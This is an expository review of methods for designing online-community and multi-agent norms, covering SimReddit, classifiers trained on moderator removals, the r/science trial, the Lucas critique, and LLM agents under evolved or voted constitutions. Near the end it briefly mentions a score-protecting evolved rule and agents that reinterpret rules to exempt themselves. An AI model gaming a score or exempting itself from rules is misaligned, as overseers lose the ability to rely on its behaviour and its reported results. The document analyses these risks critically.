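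The researchers built SimReddit, a tool that fills a planned community with simulated members. It imitates Reddit, a site of over a million communities called *subreddits*. The designer describes the community's purpose, writes its rules and invents about ten members, such as a tennis fan or a troll. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, expands these into a thousand members and writes their posts and replies. The designer can also generate the same conversation several times to see other ways it might go.

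To test how realistic the generated conversations were, Park and colleagues recreated 50 subreddits that had opened after the release of GPT-3. They showed people pairs of conversations, one real and one generated, and asked which was real. People chose wrongly 41% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The error rate was 32% when paid volunteers wrote the fake conversations, and 21% when GPT-3 did not receive the community's description and rules.

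After reading the tool's simulated posts, 15 of the 16 designers revised their plans. A generated post about Russian troops in Ukraine alerted one designer, who had planned a subreddit about international affairs, to the risk of organised trolling.

But simulated conversations can look real without being typical. If insults made up 2% of comments in a real community and 20% in the simulated one, each insult might still be convincing, but a designer relying on the simulation would write far stricter rules than the community needs. Park and colleagues say their method can't predict how a community will develop, and one of the designers doubted that it could predict the effect of changing a rule.

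A more basic reason SimReddit can't measure whether a rule works is that its prompts specify whether members comply. It applies a rule against trolling by telling GPT-3 that the member's comments are not trolling. The number of troll posts then falls because the model follows that instruction, which is no evidence that the rule would deter a real troll. When a designer asks what a troll would do, the tool instead tells the model to write a trolling comment.

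Simulations can also help moderators prepare for reactions to sanctions. One designer tested a warning to a simulated troll who had mocked a beginner, and the language model generated three possible replies: an apology, an insult to the whole community, and a claim to be telling the truth. The designer planned a different response to each, from letting the troll stay to a permanent ban. The test did not show how many real trolls would apologise. A newer language model would probably write more convincing replies, but someone would still have to check whether each kind of reply is as common in a real community as in the simulation.

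### What moderators remove

An established community has its own records from which to learn norms. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) inferred norms from 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 subreddits removed between May 2016 and March 2017. They saved public comments as people posted them, then checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They thus identified norms from sanctions, on a far larger scale than in the simulated parks and restaurants.

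Written rules are a poor substitute for past behaviour as evidence of a community's norms, since about half of all subreddits have none. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied 100,000 subreddits and found that their rules depend on each community's context but also share common features.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their 100 subreddits, using equal numbers of removed and remaining comments. They then ran all 2.8 million removed comments through every classifier to estimate whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed a comment if it had been posted there. Finally, they grouped subreddits whose classifiers agreed, sorted the comments into topics, and had three people work out which norm the comments in each topic violated.

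The result was 44 norms at three levels:

- Eight *macro* norms apply nearly everywhere. They prohibit personal attacks, racist and homophobic abuse, and links to pornography, among other things. At least 96 of the 100 classifiers agreed on the comments behind them.
- Twenty-one *meso* norms apply in groups of subreddits. One group of 22, which includes r/science and r/AskHistorians, removes jokes and personal reactions.
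- Fifteen *micro* norms apply in single subreddits. For example, r/askscience removes explanations based on high-school science.

The evidence is stronger for the macro norms than for the micro norms. The classifiers had an average F1 score of 71.4%, which combines the share of removed comments they found with the share of their removal predictions that were correct. If the paper calculated F1 in the usual way, a program that marked every comment as removed would have scored 66.7% on the same data. When 96 weak classifiers agree, a chance error is unlikely, although they may all share a bias. But a micro norm comes from comments that one classifier would remove and nearly all the others would keep, and a mistake by that one classifier would produce the same pattern.

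Some of the norms are odd, such as prohibitions on hedging too much and on showing a lack of confidence in one's own position. Moderators may object to such comments, or they may have removed them for other reasons. The researchers had neither the moderators' reasons nor the surrounding conversations, and they couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics.

Moderators also don't see every comment, so the records count some violations as acceptable. A community may have a norm against spoilers that never appears in its records because nobody has posted any. The study treats ten months as a single period, although communities change their rules as they grow.

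A norm may be bad even if nearly every community enforces it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that new communities could adopt macro norms as defaults, but one of the eight macro norms prohibits abusing and criticising moderators. Much of what moderators removed under this norm came from members unhappy with moderators' decisions. A community that adopted all eight norms would make it harder for its members to object to the other seven.

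### Borrowing another community's decisions

If many communities remove the same kinds of comments, a new community can use their decisions before it has made many of its own. *Crossmod* (2019) describes a tool that combines classifiers trained on moderators' past decisions in other communities. For instance, if 95 of 100 classifiers predict that a comment would be removed, the tool could flag it for a moderator to check.

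The researchers designed Crossmod after interviewing 11 moderators and tested it on conversations from two subreddits with over ten million subscribers each. Four moderators reviewed a sample of comments, and Crossmod's decisions matched theirs 86% of the time. The moderators would have removed 95.3% of the comments Crossmod flagged, but 98.3% of these comments were still online.

The last figure suggests that existing moderation was missing a great deal, though it may also be partly a result of the test, since people who review comments one by one for a study may be stricter than they are at work. Either way, the fact that a comment stays online is weak evidence that the community accepts it. A method like DDNR, which treats every label as correct, would learn from these records that nearly all the flagged comments were fine.

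Researchers can reduce this error by having people check a sample of the comments that remain. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), classifiers pick out comments likely to violate macro norms, and paid annotators then judge a sample.

Transfer works only for norms that the communities share. Suppose r/science used a tool that flagged comments only when 90 of 100 classifiers agreed. Its norm against jokes is common to a group of 22 subreddits, so a harmless joke might get about 22 votes and stay up. Lowering the threshold to 20 would catch the joke, but it would also let any other group of that size impose its norms on r/science. With a threshold that low, a support forum could delete the personal stories its members came to share, because several other communities remove personal anecdotes.

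Weighting the votes of similar communities more heavily could help, but similarity is as hard to measure here as it was for traffic junctions. Two political subreddits may discuss the same topics in the same words while their moderators remove opposite opinions. Chandrasekharan and colleagues list comments with opposing views about Donald Trump as a macro violation, and note that the views moderators remove depend on the subreddit. A tool that learned from a subreddit of his supporters would remove the wrong comments in a subreddit of his opponents.

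More recent tools still leave room for human judgement. *MoMoE* (2025) presents another ensemble that moderates across communities and explains its verdicts so that moderators can overrule them. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), Reddit's optional Rules Hub instead uses AI to judge whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's own rules, and moderators choose whether it flags or removes such posts. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026. Such a tool doesn't import other communities' norms, but it can't apply unwritten norms, and most of the norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found were unwritten.

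### Why communities with a rule are different

Records of removals show what moderators enforce, but not whether a rule makes a community better. An obvious test is to compare communities with and without the rule.

*Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) compared subreddits and found more interaction between users in those that put more emphasis on restricting content. It attributes the greater interaction to the rules, but the cause could also be the reverse, because busy subreddits attract more spam and arguments, which give moderators a reason to restrict content.

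Comparing harassment in communities with and without a rule against it can be misleading. Suppose the rule always halves harassment, but busy communities have more harassment and are also more likely to adopt the rule. Communities with the rule could then have more harassment than those without it, even though the rule reduces harassment wherever it is adopted.

| | Communities with the rule | Harassing comments | Communities without it | Harassing comments |
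|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 80 | 5% | 20 | 10% |
| Quiet | 20 | 1% | 80 | 2% |
| Average of all | 100 | 4.2% | 100 | 3.6% |

The rule reduces harassment in every community that adopts it, but communities with the rule average more harassment than those without it. A program that learned from these averages would recommend abolishing the rule.

Comparing busy communities only with other busy ones would solve this problem. Researchers can make the same adjustment for anything they have measured, such as size or topic, but they may not have measured how committed the moderators are or how quarrelsome the members are. Comparing each community before and after it adopts a rule removes differences that stay the same over time. However, moderators often adopt a rule after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without the rule.

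### Assigning rules at random

A randomised trial avoids these problems because chance decides where the rule applies. Matias (2019), in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, ran one in r/science, which had 13 million subscribers. The trial covered 2,190 discussions over about a month in 2016. Some randomly chosen discussions began with a message that listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and gave the number of moderators, which was 1,200. A discussion of a heated topic had an even chance of getting the message.

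Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reports that, without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules. The message raised this by 8.4 percentage points, to about 61%. According to Matias's abstract, 70% more newcomers took part on average with the message.

Together, these two results imply that the message lowers the share of comments that break the rules but raises their number. Suppose 100 newcomers would each have commented once without the message, and about 47 of those comments would have broken the rules. With the message, there would be 170 comments, and about 66 would break the rules, so moderators would have about 40% more to remove. Whether this is a good result depends on whether the designer wants better behaviour per comment, more participation, or less work for moderators.

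The trial also can't separate two effects of the message. It may have made the same people behave better, and it may have attracted people who were more likely to behave well. Matias concludes that both happened. The trial measured compliance by moderators' decisions, and moderators could see the message too, so it may have influenced their judgement as well as newcomers' behaviour.

Matias randomised whether the rules were announced, but jokes were against the rules in all 2,190 discussions. The trial is therefore good evidence for displaying rules where newcomers will see them, but it doesn't show whether r/science is better off without jokes. To find that out, the moderators would have to allow jokes in some randomly chosen discussions.

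Results like these could be used to test simulated communities. A researcher could simulate r/science with and without the message and see whether compliance rises by about eight points. SimReddit couldn't be tested this way in its original form, because it puts the rules into every simulated member's instructions and so can't distinguish members who have read them from members who haven't. Testing a newer language model would require an unpublished trial, since the model's training data may include reports of this one.

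Messages about norms don't work everywhere. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people who were about to use an imitation of a social media feed. Some messages reminded people of what others do or approve of. None had a significant effect on engagement with harmful content, although those about what others do increased engagement with relatively harmless posts. The participants had already joined the study when they saw the message, so it could do less to change who took part. This trial also measured whether people liked or shared harmful posts, while the other trial measured whether they wrote them.

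In both trials, the researchers varied only a message. Testing how a community develops under different rules requires assigning people to whole communities. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, researchers created six subreddits and randomly assigned volunteers to them for four weeks. They emphasised civility norms in two, paid people to participate in two others, and did neither in the remaining two. Random assignment makes the communities' members similar at the start, but people in the same community then influence one another. With only two communities for each approach, one persistent troll could make civility norms appear ineffective.

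## Side effects when conditions change

A norm can pass every test and still do harm once it is in force. Agents may respond to it in ways the tests didn't cover, circumstances may change, or the score used to choose it may have left out a harmful effect.

### Patterns that a new rule destroys

Suppose 1,000 cars use a highway each morning. The 900 that enter before nine get stuck in a jam, while the 100 that enter after nine have a clear road. A method that learns from these journeys could propose a ban on entering before nine, which would classify all of them correctly. Once the ban is in force, all 1,000 cars enter after nine and the jam happens then instead.

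Unlike the correlation between wipers and collisions, this one is causal. Leaving later gives a driver a faster journey, as long as few others do the same. A small trial in which 20 randomly chosen drivers left after nine would confirm this.

Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made the general argument about the models that economists used to compare policies. These models have the form

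yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x contains government policy and other outside influences, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To predict the effects of a new policy, economists changed x and left F and θ as they were. Lucas objected that F and θ summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the policies people expect. A new policy can therefore change F and θ too.

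One of his examples is consumer spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share k of the income they expect to last. If their income also has temporary ups and downs, the data will show that

extra spending per extra dollar = k × (variance of lasting income ÷ variance of all income)

If k = 0.9 and lasting income makes up a third of the variance, this is 30 cents. A government using this figure to plan a permanent tax cut would predict that people will spend 30 cents of each extra dollar, but people who know the cut is permanent would spend 90 cents.

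The figure of 30 cents gives good forecasts as long as incomes keep varying as before. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence about what a new policy would do. Similarly, DDNR's accuracy on held-back journeys is no evidence about what a new norm would do, because drivers made those journeys under the old norm.

The argument doesn't show that every pattern will break. A truck's emissions at a steady 80 km/h don't depend on the speed limit, although the number of trucks on the road might. Lucas also expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so a prediction may hold for a while.

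One remedy is to model what agents want and work out how they would respond to each rule, as Zheng and colleagues did with simulated taxpayers. This assumes that the modeller has described what agents want correctly and that the new rule doesn't change it. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that economic models built on supposedly fixed tastes and technology still have the problem. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, point out that modellers have to reduce complicated situations to a few payoffs, and that small changes in these payoffs can greatly alter the results.

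People may also see a penalty as more than an amount to pay. In the *Punish and Voice* experiment, punishment increased cooperation when people combined it with messages about the norm. A simulation whose agents consider only the size of a fine could misjudge the fine's effect.

### Evolved rules against rules that agents vote on

Niranjani and colleagues tested what happens to a learned constitution when the incentives change. Six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, played three games:

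- In the *gridworld*, agents gather resources for two building projects over 80 turns, much as in Kumar and colleagues' game.
- In the *public goods game*, each player receives 10 tokens in each of 40 rounds and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. A player can also spend a token to destroy three of another player's.
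- In the *trading game*, each trader has some goods, needs others, and can propose one exchange per round for 40 rounds. Traders don't know one another's needs.

In all three, an Overseer removes the worst performer every ten turns.

The researchers ran each game ten times under each of three arrangements. In the first, agents had no constitution. In the second, they started without one, but every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. The paper calls this deliberation, although the agents voted without any discussion. In the third, they followed a fixed constitution produced by an evolutionary search like Kumar and colleagues', which started from a blank page.

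The researchers used Kumar and colleagues' stability score but redefined productivity and conflict for each game. The averages for the gridworld and the trading game with no constitution come from the individual runs listed in the paper.

| Game | No constitution | Voted | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

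In the gridworld and the public goods game, every run with evolved rules beat every run with voted rules. Agents with evolved rules completed 92% of the gridworld projects without any attacks or thefts, compared with 70% for agents who voted. In the trading game, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no general rule can identify a good deal, because whether a deal is good depends on what each trader privately needs.

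The comparison favoured the evolved rules in two ways. The prompt for the search included the formula for the score and a statement that the group does best when everyone contributes fully, while the prompt for proposing amendments included only a summary of results so far. The researchers also reported whichever evolved constitution averaged highest over the same ten runs. But the gaps in the first two games are probably too large for this selection to explain.

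At least one evolved rule seems designed to protect the score. In the trading game, rejected offers count as conflict, and the rule lets traders reject an offer only if they don't have the requested goods. A trader that follows this rule could give away goods it needs.

### When contributing stops paying

The evolved constitution for the public goods game has three rules. Players must contribute all 10 tokens every round, spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less in the previous round (but no more than one token per round in total), and announce that they will contribute 10.

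Niranjani and colleagues then imposed these rules, unchanged, in games with a lower multiplier. If all six players contribute 10 tokens at a multiplier of 1.5, the pool grows from 60 tokens to 90 and each player gets back 15. At 0.75, the pool shrinks to 45 and each player gets back 7.5, so they would have been better off keeping their 10 tokens.

The punishment rule leaves a player worse off if they alone stop contributing. A player who keeps 10 tokens while the other five contribute also gets 6.25 from the pool, for a total of 16.25. If each of the others then spends a token on punishment, this player loses 15 and is left with 1.25, compared with 7.5 for obeying.

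| Multiplier | No constitution | Voted | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At 0.75, the evolved rules went from best to worst. (The researchers ran the games at 1.5 again for this comparison, so the top row differs slightly from the earlier results.)

The evolved rules' score hardly changed when the payout halved. This is because the paper's appendix defines productivity as the players' average wealth divided by what they would have if everyone contributed fully *at that multiplier*. Halving the multiplier halves both numbers, so the ratio stays the same. The score can still rank constitutions at a given multiplier, but a designer who watched only the score would not notice that a running community's members had lost half their income.

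The loss shows up when the productivity figures are converted back into tokens.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Voted | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 284 | 338 | 444 |
| 1.0 | 261 | 292 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 251 | 263 | 226 |

These are average tokens per player, including players whom the Overseer removed. Players last 30 of the 40 rounds on average, so if nobody contributed or punished, the average would be 300 at any multiplier. At a multiplier of 0.75, players under the evolved rules therefore end up with about a quarter less than that.

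### Did the voters adapt?

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that agents who vote propose rules that track the incentives. Their own figures suggest a different explanation.

At a multiplier of 1.0, contributing neither creates nor destroys tokens, so every group should average 300 unless its members punish one another. Groups without a constitution averaged 261. According to the appendix, nobody spent tokens on punishment in these games, but the scores are slightly lower than they would be without punishment, and the difference implies that these groups spent about 58 tokens per game on it. Each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total by four, because the target loses another three. The total loss is about 38 tokens per player, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between 261 and 300.

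The same calculation gives estimates for the other multipliers.

| | No constitution | Voted |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed per player per round, at 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Tokens contributed per player per round, at 0.75 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Tokens spent on punishment per game, at 1.5 | 55 | 20 |
| Tokens spent on punishment per game, at 0.75 | 72 | 16 |

Agents without a constitution almost stopped contributing when contributing was no longer profitable. Agents who voted kept contributing about a third of their tokens, and did better at 0.75 only because they punished one another less. These estimates come from rounded figures, but the differences are much larger than the rounding.

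The paper also emphasises that in 30 runs, voting agents never proposed that members punish one another at their own expense. It attributes this to a reluctance to sanction fellow members. But the published breakdown covers only the rules agents adopted, not every rule they proposed, and only the public goods game had an action designed for punishment. In 29 of the 30 runs, agents adopted penalties they seem to have expected the game to apply automatically, which it never did. They may have misunderstood who would enforce their rules, rather than been reluctant to punish.

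It is also unclear how much the evolved punishment rule mattered. Players with the evolved constitution contributed nearly all their tokens and spent almost none on punishment. Running the game without that rule would show whether the threat of punishment was necessary or the agents were just following the instruction to contribute.

### Rules that seem to have no purpose

The multiplier changed all at once, but communities often abandon norms gradually. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on children's stories from 10 or 20 years ago could learn parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion, and help keep them alive. A designer might therefore want to delete rules that no longer seem useful, but this can also have side effects, because such rules may help a community enforce its other rules.

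*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes *important rules*, which directly benefit someone when others follow them, from *silly rules*, which don't. Its example comes from research on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Yet these customs are norms, because the others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently.

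Their model shows how such rules could help. Members of a group of 100 meet in random pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule that governs the meeting only if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If it is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses but still learns whether the bystander punishes. Members who punish pay a small cost at every meeting to make this known. Any member can leave for good and receive nothing more.

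Apart from that cost, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members punish. The researchers simulated three situations.

- 60% of members punished, and everyone was confident of this. Silly rules then only added costs, and groups with many of them were more likely to shrink or collapse. With 60% punishing, a member gains 0.1 on average from each important meeting, because it is the victim only half the time. If there are nine silly meetings for every important one and each costs 0.02, the ten together cost a punisher 0.2.
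- 60% still punished, but something had shaken members' confidence. If silly rules were cheap enough, groups with many of them now did better. With nine silly meetings for every important one, about 75% of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules that survived lost most of their members.
- The share of punishers really had fallen, to 40%. Members were now better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster.

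In the second situation, a member that sees one bystander fail to punish lowers its estimate of the share of punishers from 60% to 40%, and may leave before learning that most members do punish. Silly rules let the member observe more bystanders without the risk of becoming a victim.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found another possible benefit, for agents that have to learn how to punish. Eight agents eat berries of 24 colours, and each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to work. After that, every further berry is worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard to learn which colour is poisonous.

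In some groups, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that breaks the taboo appears to the others in a different colour. An agent that hits the offender with a "punishing beam" gains 15 points, and the offender loses 35. If an agent hits an innocent one, the attacker loses 20 points and the victim loses 35.

Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with a taboo on the poison and another on a harmless berry avoided the poison better than groups with only the taboo on the poison. The groups with two taboos saw more violations early in training, which gave them more practice at punishing. Some groups with one taboo also relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while those with two did not.

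IRON would withdraw the taboo on the harmless berry if eating that berry never led to a conflict. Its measure of necessity does not include what agents learn from enforcing a norm.

### How strong the case for silly rules is

In the berry experiment, the second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. The researchers suggest that the burden of enforcing a pointless rule may explain why the advantage disappeared. The abstract of the published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), describes the benefit more broadly as an improvement in overall returns.

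The researchers also supplied the taboos and the reward for punishing offenders, so the experiment doesn't show that a community would invent pointless rules or choose to enforce them. Agents don't always need practice at punishing to learn norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents learned a prohibition and passed it on without sanctions. However, those agents were already willing to follow the norms they inferred, and the paper doesn't explain why an agent would comply with a norm that goes against its own interests.

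A more basic doubt is whether enforcement carries over from one rule to another. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model it always does, because each member punishes either every violation or none. People may object to the wrong clothes at a funeral but ignore a theft, in which case enforcement of the dress code would give false reassurance about theft. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines the related question of whether people who watch others punish certain violations apply what they have learned to new ones.

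Neither simulation removed a rule from a group that was already following it. Their results are a reason to check whether members still enforce the other rules after one is deleted, but not a reason to add pointless rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask, but don't answer, whether having many artificial agents that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would make it harder for people to tell how well their community enforces its norms.

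### Safeguards before a norm takes effect

Simulating a norm under varied conditions is the safeguard with the most direct evidence, since this is how Niranjani and colleagues discovered that their evolved rules could fail. But they varied the multiplier only after the search had finished. Varying it during the search might have produced a better rule. If everyone obeys and nobody punishes, the scoring formula gives these results:

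| Rule | At 1.5 | At 1.0 | At 0.75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute 10 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Never contribute | 0.350 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.475 |
| Contribute 10 only if the multiplier is above 1 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.517 |

Searching with only a multiplier of 1.5 gave no reason to include the condition in the last rule. The paper describes a version of the search that tests each candidate in all three games, but none of its 180 runs uses the result.

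The designer still has to think of the right conditions to vary, and to test enough values of each. In the berry experiment, the benefit of the second taboo depended on the number of players, the number of colours and the delay before the poison took effect, but it didn't rise or fall steadily with any of them. Testing only the extremes could therefore miss a problem in between.

Revising an existing norm as little as possible is more cautious, because it tends to keep rules whose purpose the designer doesn't understand. But a small change to a rule's text can have a large effect. Replacing "contribute 10" with "contribute 0" changes one number and reverses the rule. A designer could instead measure the size of a revision by counting how many recorded journeys would get a different verdict, though this too measures only past behaviour. Dell'Anna and colleagues didn't test whether minimal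 revisions cause fewer side effects.

### Safeguards after a norm takes effect

A trial period lets the designer see how agents respond, but the trial has to resemble the conditions in which the norm will apply. Testing the nine o'clock rule on 20 drivers would not reveal the new jam, so the designer would have to test it on everyone who uses the road.

The trial also has to last long enough. The second taboo led to more punishment at first, raised total reward later, and made little difference by the end, so the result would depend on when the trial stopped. Even a long trial can mislead if people know it is temporary, because they may respond less to a change that won't last, as in Lucas's spending example. A driver might put up with a toll for six weeks but move closer to work if it were permanent.

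Matias's experiment in r/science shows that a randomised trial is possible in a large community, although it didn't test a new norm. The halved payout in the public goods game is a reason to record plain outcomes, such as tokens or minutes, as well as the score during any trial.

Members may notice a problem before the designer does, so another option is to let them vote on changes to the rules. In experiments by Niranjani and colleagues, voting gave better results than having no constitution at every multiplier in the public goods game, but not reliably in the gridworld or the trading game. One gridworld run with voting scored 0.115, less than half the average without a constitution.

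Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by starting with an evolved constitution and letting agents amend it, but they haven't tested this. It would work in the shrinking-pool game only if the agents voted to repeal the rule on contributions, and there is some reason to doubt they would. The agents who wrote their own rules kept contributing when the multiplier was 0.75, and the agents with evolved rules obeyed them even though their instructions were meant to include the multiplier.

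A more ambitious proposal is to let agents reconsider a rule in light of the reasons for it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats rules as stored results of agreements that people would reach. An AI system could work out these agreements again when circumstances change. Such a system would take into account that an "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer matter once the emergency is over. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that a constitution that favours judgement over fixed rules should, in principle, cope better with new circumstances.

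However, Kumar and colleagues' agents did much better with specific instructions than with general principles they had to interpret. An agent that is allowed to reinterpret a rule may also find reasons to exempt itself, and other agents can no longer be sure what it will do. A designer could limit this by writing the reason for a norm into the norm itself as a condition, such as "contribute 10 tokens as long as the pool grows". Any agent can check that condition, but it covers only the change the designer thought of.
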